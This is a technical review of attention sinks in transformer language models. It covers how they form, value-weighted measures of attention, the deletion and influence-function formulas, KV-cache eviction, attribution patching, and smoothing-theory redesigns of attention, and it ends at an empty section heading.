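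In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly measured the first token's share of attention in a model with 15 billion parameters. It averaged 46.7% across layers and was 83% in one layer.

Some definitions of a sink depend on the length of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token whose column sum exceeds a multiple of the average, and gives 1,000 as an example. The average is always 1 and a column sum cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink at that multiple. A fixed threshold on the column mean is instead easier to pass in short texts.

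Sinks may be much weaker in some of the newest models. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies each head's output by factors between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. This cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Kimi K3, which has a million-token context, uses similar gates. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out that K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements. Their own tests don't show whether the gates weaken sinks in K3, because the models they tested had about a million parameters and gating didn't reproduce the effect in them.

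### Why models form sinks

Most explanations start with the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still attend to something. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it writes almost nothing, which researchers call a no-op. Barbero and colleagues describe a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker, a special token at the beginning of the input. In this head, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

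Some tasks force a softmax model to form an attention sink. Ran-Milo (2026) proves this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* for a task where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. The value matrix can't send ordinary tokens to zero, because the model needs their content at the trigger. At non-trigger positions, any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start marker. For deeper models, the proof shows only that a sink appears somewhere in the network. Attention with ReLU weights, which needn't sum to one, solves the task without a sink.

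Training experiments also support this. Gu and colleagues trained two language models with a billion parameters each, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid weights that didn't have to sum to one. Sinks appeared in 45% of heads in the softmax model and 2.5% in the sigmoid model, whose loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

They also gave each head of a smaller model an extra learned key, with its value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the loss hardly changed. When they instead fixed the extra value vector at a length of 20, the sink mostly moved back to the first token. I think this is the best evidence for the no-op explanation, because changing what the sink would pass on changed where the attention went.

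Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that a gate removed the sinks only if it depended on the token's current hidden state. Gates that were constant, or depended only on position or on the original token, left strong sinks in place. We would expect this if heads use sinks to switch off in some contexts but not others.

Barbero and colleagues argue that having many heads switched off helps a model because repeated averaging makes tokens too similar, as in rank collapse, and sinks slow this down. When they trained models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent with contexts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones. In Gemma 7B, changing one word altered the other tokens' vectors far more without the start marker. This test is less convincing because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In one of their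 own small models, which always had the marker during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

None of this explains why the sink is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues suggested that it is because every query can attend to that token. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, found another reason. The first token can attend only to itself, so it receives its own value unmixed with others. When they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.1% to 74%. The share rose in all five models they tested, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Giving the first key the rotation of a random later position had little effect.

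Sun and colleagues trace the next steps in Llama and Qwen models. Early layers push the first token's vector in a consistent direction, and a feed-forward block then makes a few of its coordinates very large. Normalisation turns the result into nearly the same vector whatever the token was, so its key is nearly constant and heads can learn queries that point in a similar direction. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's key is shorter than the others, so the key-length multiplier doesn't explain its high scores.

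Sinks don't require enormous coordinates either. When Sun and colleagues replaced the normalisation with a bounded function, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the share of heads with sinks rose from 46% to 61%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned query bias, the first layer's processing of the position vector and the structure of the key matrix. Other models have sinks but lack at least one of these parts, so there is probably no single mechanism.

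A few researchers think that sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. In a text-only decoder, the first token can't summarise the text, because the causal mask keeps later tokens out of its vector. A sink could summarise text only if it came later in the sequence.

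### High leverage on a constant

If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's value in a given head is the same vector every time. No edit to the rest of the text can change it. The head's output then splits into two parts:

$$r_i = A_{i1}\,v_1 + (1 - A_{i1})\,\bar r_i$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the weighted average over all the other tokens. With a weight of 0.9 on the marker, the head writes a fixed vector plus a tenth of that average. The marker has very high leverage, but its value vector never varies. Its weight $A_{i1}$ does change from one query to the next, and this scales the contribution of the other tokens by $1 - A_{i1}$.

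A sink partly resembles the regression point that lies on the line through the others. Removing that point left the fit unchanged, but removing a sink makes the head rescale its other weights, here by a factor of ten.

### Weighting by the size of the value

To see what a token contributes, we need the vector that its weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as a sum of transformed values and measure the length of each term:

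$$\|A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\| = A_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

If the model has a value bias, $f$ includes it. The length is measured after the output projection, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the value vectors.

Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed value of length 0.05, while two other tokens have weights of 0.06 and 0.04 and lengths of 1 and 2. The three contributions have lengths of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.08, so the sink contributes least even though it receives 90% of the attention.

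Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token got a large share of the attention but contributed little to the output. Its weight and the length of its transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. More frequent words also had shorter transformed values, but attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency. In a German–English translation model, multiplying each weight by the length of the transformed value matched source words to their translations more accurately than using the weights alone.

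Later work found short value vectors at the sinks of other models. Gu and colleagues reported them for the first token of Llama 3 8B, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the entries of the sink's value vector vary much less than the entries of other tokens' value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) added a dedicated sink token to diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes. In the middle layers, this token received a large share of the attention and had a much shorter value vector than the other tokens.

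A contribution's length doesn't reflect its direction, so two long contributions that point in opposite directions both count as large even though they cancel. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando et al., 2022) instead scores each token by how close its contribution is to the layer's whole output. A 2021 follow-up by Kobayashi's group included the residual stream and normalisation, and found that attention mixes tokens less than earlier analyses had assumed. Neither method accounts for how a sink token with a value of zero shrinks the other tokens' contributions by taking attention weight from them.

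### The dispute over attention as explanation

Three papers from 2019 reached conflicting conclusions about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Their experiments mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer just before the classifier, where a weight affects the prediction much more directly than it does in a transformer.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace ran two kinds of test. They compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients and the effect of leaving the word out, and found that the rankings often agreed only weakly. They also searched for very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that a model's weights are a poor explanation of its answer if it would have given the same answer while attending to other words.

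Such alternatives are easy to construct. In the running example, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on values of 1, 4 and 10 give an output of 2.5. So do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which ignore the third token. With 1,000 tokens and 64-dimensional values, there are at least 935 independent ways to adjust the weights without changing the output.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight often didn't change it. When they removed items from the highest weight down, they often had to remove many before the prediction changed. Rankings that used gradients tended to require fewer removals. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to an item's importance.

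In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one example at a time, independently of the model that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, which was possible to a degree. But when they transferred the resulting weights to a simpler classifier, those weights usually worked worse than the original ones, so the original weights had captured something useful about the words. On some datasets, uniform weights did as well as learned ones, which makes those datasets unsuitable for testing attention. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

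I think the reply succeeds against the search for alternative weights, since the existence of another route to an answer doesn't show that the model used it. But the reply doesn't justify treating raw weights as importance scores, which sinks have made untenable for transformers. If weight measured importance, the start marker would be the most important token in almost every text given to Llama 3. An attention weight exactly describes one step in a head's arithmetic, but testing whether the prediction depends on that step requires an intervention, such as removing the head.

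### Equal column sums, different effects

A token has a column sum of 1 whether it gets a weight of 1 from one query or 0.01 from each of 100 queries. In the first case, changing the token's value moves one output by the full amount of the change, while in the second it moves each of 100 outputs by 1% of that amount. The sums of squared weights in the two columns are 1 and 0.01, so reporting them next to the column sums separates the two cases. Reporting the attention sink separately also helps, since it can otherwise hide every difference among the remaining tokens.

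For a stored attention pattern, leverage gives the exact change in every output when a value changes, without rerunning the model. Across several layers, the calculation has to include every route from one token to another. Barbero and colleagues bound the total effect by multiplying the attention weights along each route, adding up the products and allowing for how much each layer can amplify a change. Their bound leaves out how changing a token shifts the weights themselves. It still shows that one head's column can be a poor guide to a token's influence, because a token that gets no attention from the final position in one layer can still affect that position through another token that attended to it in an earlier layer.

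## Deletion and influence functions: what changes when a token is removed

Leverage measures how a head's output responds when a token's value changes. Deleting the token also makes the softmax redistribute the token's weight over the remaining tokens, so the output can change a lot even if the token added nothing to the average.

### The exact effect of deleting a key

Take one query, with weights $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, values $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ and output $f = \sum_j a_j v_j$. Deleting key $i$ takes $a_i v_i$ out of the sum. The other weights add up to only $1 - a_i$, so the softmax over the remaining keys divides each of them by that amount. The new output is

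$$f_{-i} = \frac{f - a_i v_i}{1 - a_i}$$

and subtracting $f$ gives the deletion effect:

$$f_{-i} - f = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(f - v_i)$$

The formula is exact and works for vectors as well as single numbers. In the running example, where the output is 2.5, it gives these results.

| Key | Weight | Value | Contribution to the sum | Output after deletion | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
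| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 6.0 | +3.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.667 | −0.833 |

Deleting the third key changes the output more than deleting the second, even though the third has half the weight, because its value is 7.5 away from the output and the second key's value is only 1.5 away. The first key contributes the least to the sum, but deleting it changes the output by far the most.

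Some experiments instead set a weight to zero after the softmax and leave the others unchanged. This subtracts the key's contribution from the output, which would change by −0.7, −0.8 and −1.0 for the three keys. For the first key, even the sign differs from the deletion effect.

The deletion effect also equals $a_i(f_{-i} - v_i)$, the key's weight times the average of the other values minus its own value. The same formula works for a group of keys, using their combined weight and average value. Deleting the first two keys changes the output by 7.5, to 10, although their separate effects add up to only 3.125.

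*ForesightKV* (2026) proves a related bound. If no value vector is longer than $C$, deleting keys with a combined weight of $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $2C\epsilon$, since two averages of such vectors are at most $2C$ apart. Deleting a key with a small weight therefore has a small effect on that head's output, but deleting one with a large weight can leave the output unchanged if its value equals the average of the rest.

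### Deleting a sink

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a sink whose value is 0 and 0.1 on a token whose value is 5. The output is 0.5. The sink contributes nothing to the sum, but it keeps the output small by taking most of the weight. Deleting the sink raises the other token's weight to 1 and the output to 5.

This helps explain why perplexity rose sharply when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens of a long text from memory. They also trained two 160-million-parameter models, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. When streaming long texts, the ordinary model needed several initial tokens in memory to keep its perplexity stable, while the other needed only its sink token.

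### Deciding which tokens to forget

Engineers use the deletion formula to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text. When the cache is full, eviction methods permanently delete entries. Many delete the tokens that receive the least attention. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes the token whose removal changes the attention output least, measured by the length of the change vector. Adding this rule to three attention-based methods improved their average results on LongBench, by more than 30% for H2O.

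The deletion effect is exact only for the query that produced the weights, but an evicted token is unavailable to every later query too. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) therefore assumes that future queries will weight all $n$ cached tokens equally. With $a_i = 1/n$, the deletion effect has length $\|v_i - \bar v\|/(n-1)$, where $\bar v$ is the mean value, so the safest token to delete is the one whose value is closest to the mean.

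The test used texts of about 8,000 tokens and a cache that held 2,048. With the distances alone, Qwen3.5-4B kept 97.6% of its full-cache accuracy. It kept only 67.6% when the distances were multiplied by $a_i/(1-a_i)$, computed from current attention weights. The deletion effect for one query evidently can be a poor guide to which tokens will matter for later queries. The gap was smaller in Llama 3.1-8B, which kept 88.1% with the distances alone and 78.8% with the multiplier, and a method based on the lengths of keys did better than both.

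These comparisons don't test the deletion of sinks, because every method kept the first token. Some of the models also barely have a sink at that token. Park and colleagues found that the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention in almost no heads of Qwen3.5 or GPT-OSS-20B, whose softmax includes a learned sink.

An eviction rule that ignores values also causes an error that nobody can reliably estimate from what remains in the cache. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) proves this for deterministic rules. In the running example, suppose the rule deletes the third key. If that key's value had been 100 instead of 10, the deletion effect would have been −9.83 instead of −0.833, but the surviving keys and values would be the same.

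### The influence function and its error

An influence function measures the effect of a slight change in an observation's weight. For a head, multiply the exponentiated score of key $i$ by $1 + \varepsilon$ before the softmax normalises it. The output becomes

$$f(\varepsilon) = \frac{f + \varepsilon\, a_i v_i}{1 + \varepsilon\, a_i}$$

and its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is the influence function:

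$$\left.\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = a_i\,(v_i - f)$$

Hampel's original version adds a small amount of weight at a point, regardless of the weight already there, so it gives $v_i - f$ without the factor $a_i$. The version with $a_i$ suits a head better because it is also the derivative of the output with respect to the key's score.

Deleting the key corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$. Extrapolating the slope to that point predicts a change of $a_i(f - v_i)$, but the true change is larger by a factor of exactly $1/(1 - a_i)$. For the first key in the running example, the predicted change is 1.05 and the true change is 3.5. The predictions for the other two keys, −0.3 and −0.75, are much closer to the true changes of −0.375 and −0.833 because those keys have less weight to redistribute.

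The error can also distort the ranking of keys by importance. In the sink example, the forecasts are +0.45 for deleting the sink and −0.45 for deleting the other token, so the two keys appear equally important, but the true effects are +4.5 and −0.5. In general, the forecast is $a_i(1-a_i)$ times the gap between the other values' average and $v_i$, whereas the true effect is $a_i$ times that gap. As a key's weight approaches 1, the forecast approaches zero while the true effect approaches the gap itself.

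Statisticians correct for the same factor in leave-one-out cross-validation. To find how well a Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts $y_i$ without using it, they don't need to recompute the fit:

$$y_i - \hat y_i^{(-i)} = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - S_{ii}}$$

In the opening regression example, the first response is 1 and its fitted value is 2.5, so its residual is −1.5. Its own weight is 0.7, so the leave-one-out residual is −1.5/0.3 = −5. This agrees with the deletion formula, which predicts 6 without that observation. The same shortcut works for least-squares regression, with the leverage $h_{ii}$ in place of $S_{ii}$.

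Cross-validation always deletes the observation it is predicting, whereas an auditor can delete any key for any query.

### Attention knockout

Researchers who study language models call this deletion "attention knockout". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set the score between two chosen tokens to $-\infty$ before the softmax. This sets the key's weight to zero and rescales the other weights, as in the deletion formula. They did this in all heads over several neighbouring layers at once, then measured the change in the probability of the model's prediction.

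Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 factual prompts that each model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. They blocked attention in 9 of 48 layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 of 28 in GPT-J. Preventing the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token before information about the subject.

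The rescaling complicates this reading. In the Beats Music prompt, the subject includes the first token, which is a sink in most heads of a GPT-2 model this size, so some of the drop could come from amplifying the remaining tokens rather than losing facts about the company. The conclusion about the order of the two stages is safer, since that order also held when Geva and colleagues changed the order of subject and relation in the prompt. Deleting a token with a similar weight but an irrelevant value would be a useful control for the size of the drop.

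Later work suggests that the mechanism differs between models. Geva and colleagues traced most of the information stored at the subject's last token to early feed-forward layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of whole layers and found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more at that position than feed-forward layers did. But blocking a whole layer doesn't identify which tokens its heads depended on.

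### Attribution patching and saturated attention

Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value from a second prompt and reruns the rest of the model. Testing every component this way takes too long in a large model. With a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, each requiring its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using a gradient:

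$$\hat I(n) = \big(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{original}}\big)^{\!\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the component's value and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the negative log probability of the correct next token. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to cover every component on a pair of prompts. Like the influence function, this method extrapolates linearly from a slope measured at the starting point, but it measures that slope through the rest of the model.

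It therefore has the same problem when one key holds nearly all the weight. If one key's score changes and the others stay fixed, its weight follows an S-shaped curve with slope $a_i(1-a_i)$. If a key has a weight of 0.999 and patching lowers its score by 10, the slope predicts a drop in weight of 0.01, but the actual drop is 0.956, to 0.043. The slope also underestimates the rise when a key with a very small weight has its score raised by a large amount. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a key with weight $\alpha$ gains a large weight only after its score rises by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

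Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) fixed this part of the method in *AtP*. When they patch a query or a key, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the example above, the fixed method would use the true drop of 0.956 in the key's weight.

Their second repair deals with cancellation. A component may help a prediction directly and hurt it through later layers, so a small error in one estimate can make the total look close to zero. Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimate with the gradient through one layer set to zero, repeat this for each layer, and average the absolute values. The combined method, AtP\*, needs one backward pass per layer, which is its main extra computation.

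They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts differed in a city and its country (Barcelona and Spain, Beijing and China), another in the names of people at a bar, and a third consisted of unrelated text. For attention, they treated every query, key, value and head output at every position as a separate component. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, including those used to check each candidate by activation patching.

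Plain attribution patching already beat the alternatives tested, such as patching random groups of components, but AtP\* found important components that plain attribution patching had missed. On the city prompts in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. Many of the missed components were queries and keys that greatly changed some attention weight when patched, as we would expect if saturation caused the misses. The second repair helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

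### Errors that recomputing the softmax doesn't fix

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error comes from later layers. They measured how sharply the model's output curves as a component changes and compared this with the curvature of the component itself. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66, and their correlation was only 0.04. They then added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the component and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. For large changes, they split the patch into five steps and applied the correction at each one.

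The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The name task is to identify which of two people received something, and the factual task is to supply a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
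| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

The correction works very well on some tasks and barely helps on others. In Pythia-410M, a single step made the estimates much worse, because the change was too large for a second-order approximation. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one head 27th when its true rank was 7th, and the one-step correction moved it to 12th.

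Zhang and Wang describe local repairs such as AtP\* as incomplete, but they left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on smaller components. The two findings are compatible, because a patch to a query or key passes through that head's own softmax, where saturation can be severe, while a patch to a head's output passes only through the nonlinearities of later layers.

Even the exact deletion effect can be misleading. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 on values of 1, 1 and 0, deleting either of the first two keys leaves the output at 1, because the other takes over its weight. Deleting both changes the output to 0. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. The influence function is also zero for the first two keys, since $v_i = f$. Neither the influence function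 nor recomputing the softmax with one key removed at a time can reveal their joint importance.

The GIM paper reports self-repair in every input examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and the task. These counts also depend on the paper's cut-offs, such as ignoring weights below 0.01. GIM raises the softmax temperature while computing gradients, which approximates the effect of changing several scores together. It also adjusts the gradients of normalisation layers and multiplications. On a benchmark that tests whether selected connections reproduce a model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method tested on all the tasks.

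Zhang and Wang got the opposite result when they tested GIM on single components. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 54.71% on the GPT-2 name task. GIM is meant to estimate the joint effect of several changes, so it should disagree with a test that changes one component at a time. Edin and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the causal question. An auditor should delete a token alone to find out whether the model depends on that token, but has to delete several together to find out whether it depends on a fact they carry.

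### Removing a token from the prompt

The deletion formula holds for one query in one head with everything else fixed. But removing a token from the prompt also changes the later tokens' queries, keys and values from the second layer onwards. With rotary position embedding, it moves every later token one position closer to the tokens before the gap.

Removing a word's key in a late layer can have a smaller effect than deleting the word from the input, since earlier layers may already have copied the word's information to other tokens. For the first token, removing the key can have the larger effect. If the text has no fixed start marker, deleting the first word makes the second word the new first token, and it can become the attention sink instead. Evicting the first token from the cache after the model has read the text leaves later queries without such a replacement.

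Later layers can also compensate for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing one attention layer's output caused another attention layer to make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught it to compensate for missing parts. Normalisation can have a similar effect, because removing one component shortens the residual stream vector and normalisation then scales up what remains.

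If removing a token barely changes the prediction, the model may not have used the token, or it may have used it but compensated for its loss. An auditor can separate these cases by measuring the change in the head's own output and then following it through the later layers. Reusing the attention weights from the original run helps to show how much of the effect depends on shifts in attention. In one set of measurements, *Whose Effect Is It?* found that patching a whole hidden state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights stayed fixed.

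### Which training examples shaped a head

Influence functions can also trace a head's behaviour back to the data that trained it. The deleted item is then a training example and not a token in the prompt, and deleting it changes the model's parameters. Suppose training finds parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Giving training example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ shifts the minimum, and setting the new gradient to zero gives

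$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the training set. Multiplying by the gradient of any quantity $m(\theta)$ gives the example's influence on that quantity:

$$\frac{dm}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla_\theta m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The influence function for a head is a special case of the general formula for $d\hat\theta/d\varepsilon$. A head's output $f$ minimises $\tfrac12\sum_j a_j \|v_j - f\|^2$. The second derivative of this sum is 1 in each coordinate, and the gradient of key $i$'s term is $a_i(f - v_i)$, so the formula gives $a_i(v_i - f)$ again.

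Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from robust statistics to neural networks. They avoided computing all of $H$ by using only gradients and products of $H$ with a vector. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using a structured approximation to $H$. They found that a training sequence's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the test text.

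To study a head, a researcher can choose an $m$ that measures what the head does. For heads that attend to the previous token, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the attention weight on that token. For induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, it uses the head's direct contribution to the copied token's score. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) followed a small Pythia model through training and found that the influence between tokens in repeated passages jumped as induction heads formed. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the jump.

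Individual influence scores are open to doubt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating $H^{-1}$, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour. As with an attention head, the forecast also gets worse as the deletion gets larger. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, showed that for linear models, adding a second-order term improves forecasts of the effect of removing groups of examples.

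Attention may make influence scores less stable. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, compared a small network with and without a simplified attention step. They slightly altered training images and counted how many of the most influential ones switched between helping and hurting a prediction. On ten-class tests, 19–35% switched with attention and 3–4% without it. When the task was only to tell cars from planes, 14–16% switched with or without attention.

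Their explanation concerns a different kernel, which compares training examples. In very wide ordinary networks this kernel barely changes during training, which makes influence estimates more reliable. Minoza and colleagues prove that their attention network would need a width of more than $10^{24}$ to behave this way on a standard set of handwritten digits. But their attention step has no softmax or learned queries, keys or values, and it averages over all the training images instead of the tokens in a text. The result is a reason to check whether influence scores are stable in language models, but it doesn't establish how unstable they are.

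### The influence of examples in the prompt

A prompt can contain training examples, such as twenty labeled film reviews followed by a review to classify. The model's parameters don't change while it reads them, so the formula for trained parameters doesn't apply directly. *DETAIL* (2024) instead assumes that the model internally performs something like a ridge regression. The method takes a hidden state from a middle layer for each example, fits a ridge regression from these states to the labels, and computes influence on the regression's coefficients.

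To find mislabelled examples, DETAIL computes each example's influence on its own prediction. Apart from terms from the ridge penalty, this influence is proportional to the squared residual times the leverage, both of which also appear in Cook's distance. In tests with four wrong labels among twenty examples, DETAIL found the errors much faster than deleting each example and rerunning the model. Deletion did little better than chance and took about ten times as long. It may have done poorly because the other nineteen examples supplied nearly the same information.

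DETAIL can also choose which examples to keep. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, accuracy after removing ten of twenty examples was 74.7% with DETAIL's choices and 65.4% with random ones. Choosing examples by scores computed on the open model Vicuna-7B raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, whose internal states are not public, by an average of 17.9 percentage points over random choices on four tasks.

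The scores are useful because they transfer between models, but this also makes them weaker evidence about any one model's mechanism. A mislabeled example is likely to hurt many kinds of learner, and a regression on good hidden states could detect it even if neither model performs ridge regression.

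## Bias and over-smoothing: how smoothing theory has been used to redesign attention

Statisticians have long known how to reduce certain faults of local averages, and since about 2022 several groups have redesigned attention to reduce the same faults. They argue that attention is a kernel smoother, a kind of local average, so it should share these faults. The redesigned models often score slightly better than standard ones, but the groups rarely measured the fault in a trained head before trying to correct it.

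### Where a local average goes wrong

Suppose the responses follow the line $y = x$ with no noise, and there are observations at −1, 0 and 1. A Gaussian local average with a bandwidth of 1 gives exactly 0 at $x = 0$, because the errors on the two sides cancel. Adding an observation at 0.5 puts more weight on the right side and raises the estimate to 0.14. This is design bias, which arises when the function slopes and the inputs are unevenly spread. It is worse at the edge of the data. With observations at 0, 1 and 2, the estimate at 0 is 0.50, because both neighbours are on the same side.

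The size of the bias follows from a short expansion. At a distance $u$ from $x$, the true function differs from $m(x)$ by about $m'(x)u + \tfrac12 m''(x)u^2$, and the density of inputs is about $f(x) + f'(x)u$. Multiply these and average over a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h$. The terms in $u$ cancel and $u^2$ averages to $h^2$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat m(x)] - m(x) \approx h^2\left[\tfrac12 m''(x) + \frac{m'(x)\,f'(x)}{f(x)}\right]$$

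The first term flattens peaks and fills in valleys, and the second is the design bias. At an edge the terms in $u$ no longer cancel, so the bias is proportional to $h$ instead of $h^2$. For evenly spread inputs, the edge bias is about $0.8h$ times the slope.

Each smoothing pass removes more detail. A pattern in the data that keeps 80% of its height after one pass keeps only 26% after six.

### Fitting a local line

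Local linear regression fits a weighted straight line around $x$ and uses the line's height at $x$ as the estimate. This removes the design bias from the leading term and reduces the bias at the edge to order $h^2$, but the curvature term remains. In the edge example, it recovers the line $y = x$, so the estimate is 0.

The result is still a weighted sum of the responses, with weights of 0.93, 0.13 and −0.07, compared with 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 for the local average. The bias is lower, but the variance nearly doubles because the sum of squared weights rises from 0.46 to 0.89.

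Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, build this into an attention layer. For each query they find the vector $b$ and matrix $W$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,\|v_j - b - W(k_j - q_i)\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the exponentiated score, and they output $b$. A very large $\lambda$ forces $W$ to zero and gives ordinary attention back.

They prove that if the function is steep enough at the edge, the squared error of a local average shrinks no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ with $n$ keys in $d$ dimensions, while a local linear fit achieves $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Both rates are impractically slow for a real head, since with 64-dimensional keys, halving the error would take about 5.3 million times as many keys at the first rate and 131,000 times at the second. The theorem may be more relevant if the keys vary in only a few directions.

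The experiments use synthetic data. In one, each sequence has 1,024 key–value pairs divided into segments, each with its own linear rule and its own region of key space. The attention layers had no trained projections. Local linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention and, unlike softmax attention, kept improving within each segment. Because the rules are linear, this test favours a method that fits lines. In small trained models, local linear attention also did better on regression and on recalling stored pairs, but it only matched softmax attention at tracking a series of swaps. Local linear attention needs far more computation, and Zuo and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work.

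Measuring the edge bias of an existing head requires choosing where to place its keys relative to the query. Adding the same vector to every key leaves softmax attention unchanged but shifts the keys relative to the query, which changes the local linear fit's prediction. For example, if each value equals its key, adding 1 to every key while keeping the values fixed leaves the average unchanged but lowers the prediction by 1. A model trained with local linear attention learns coordinates in which the correction is useful, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

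### Smoothing the residual and adding it back

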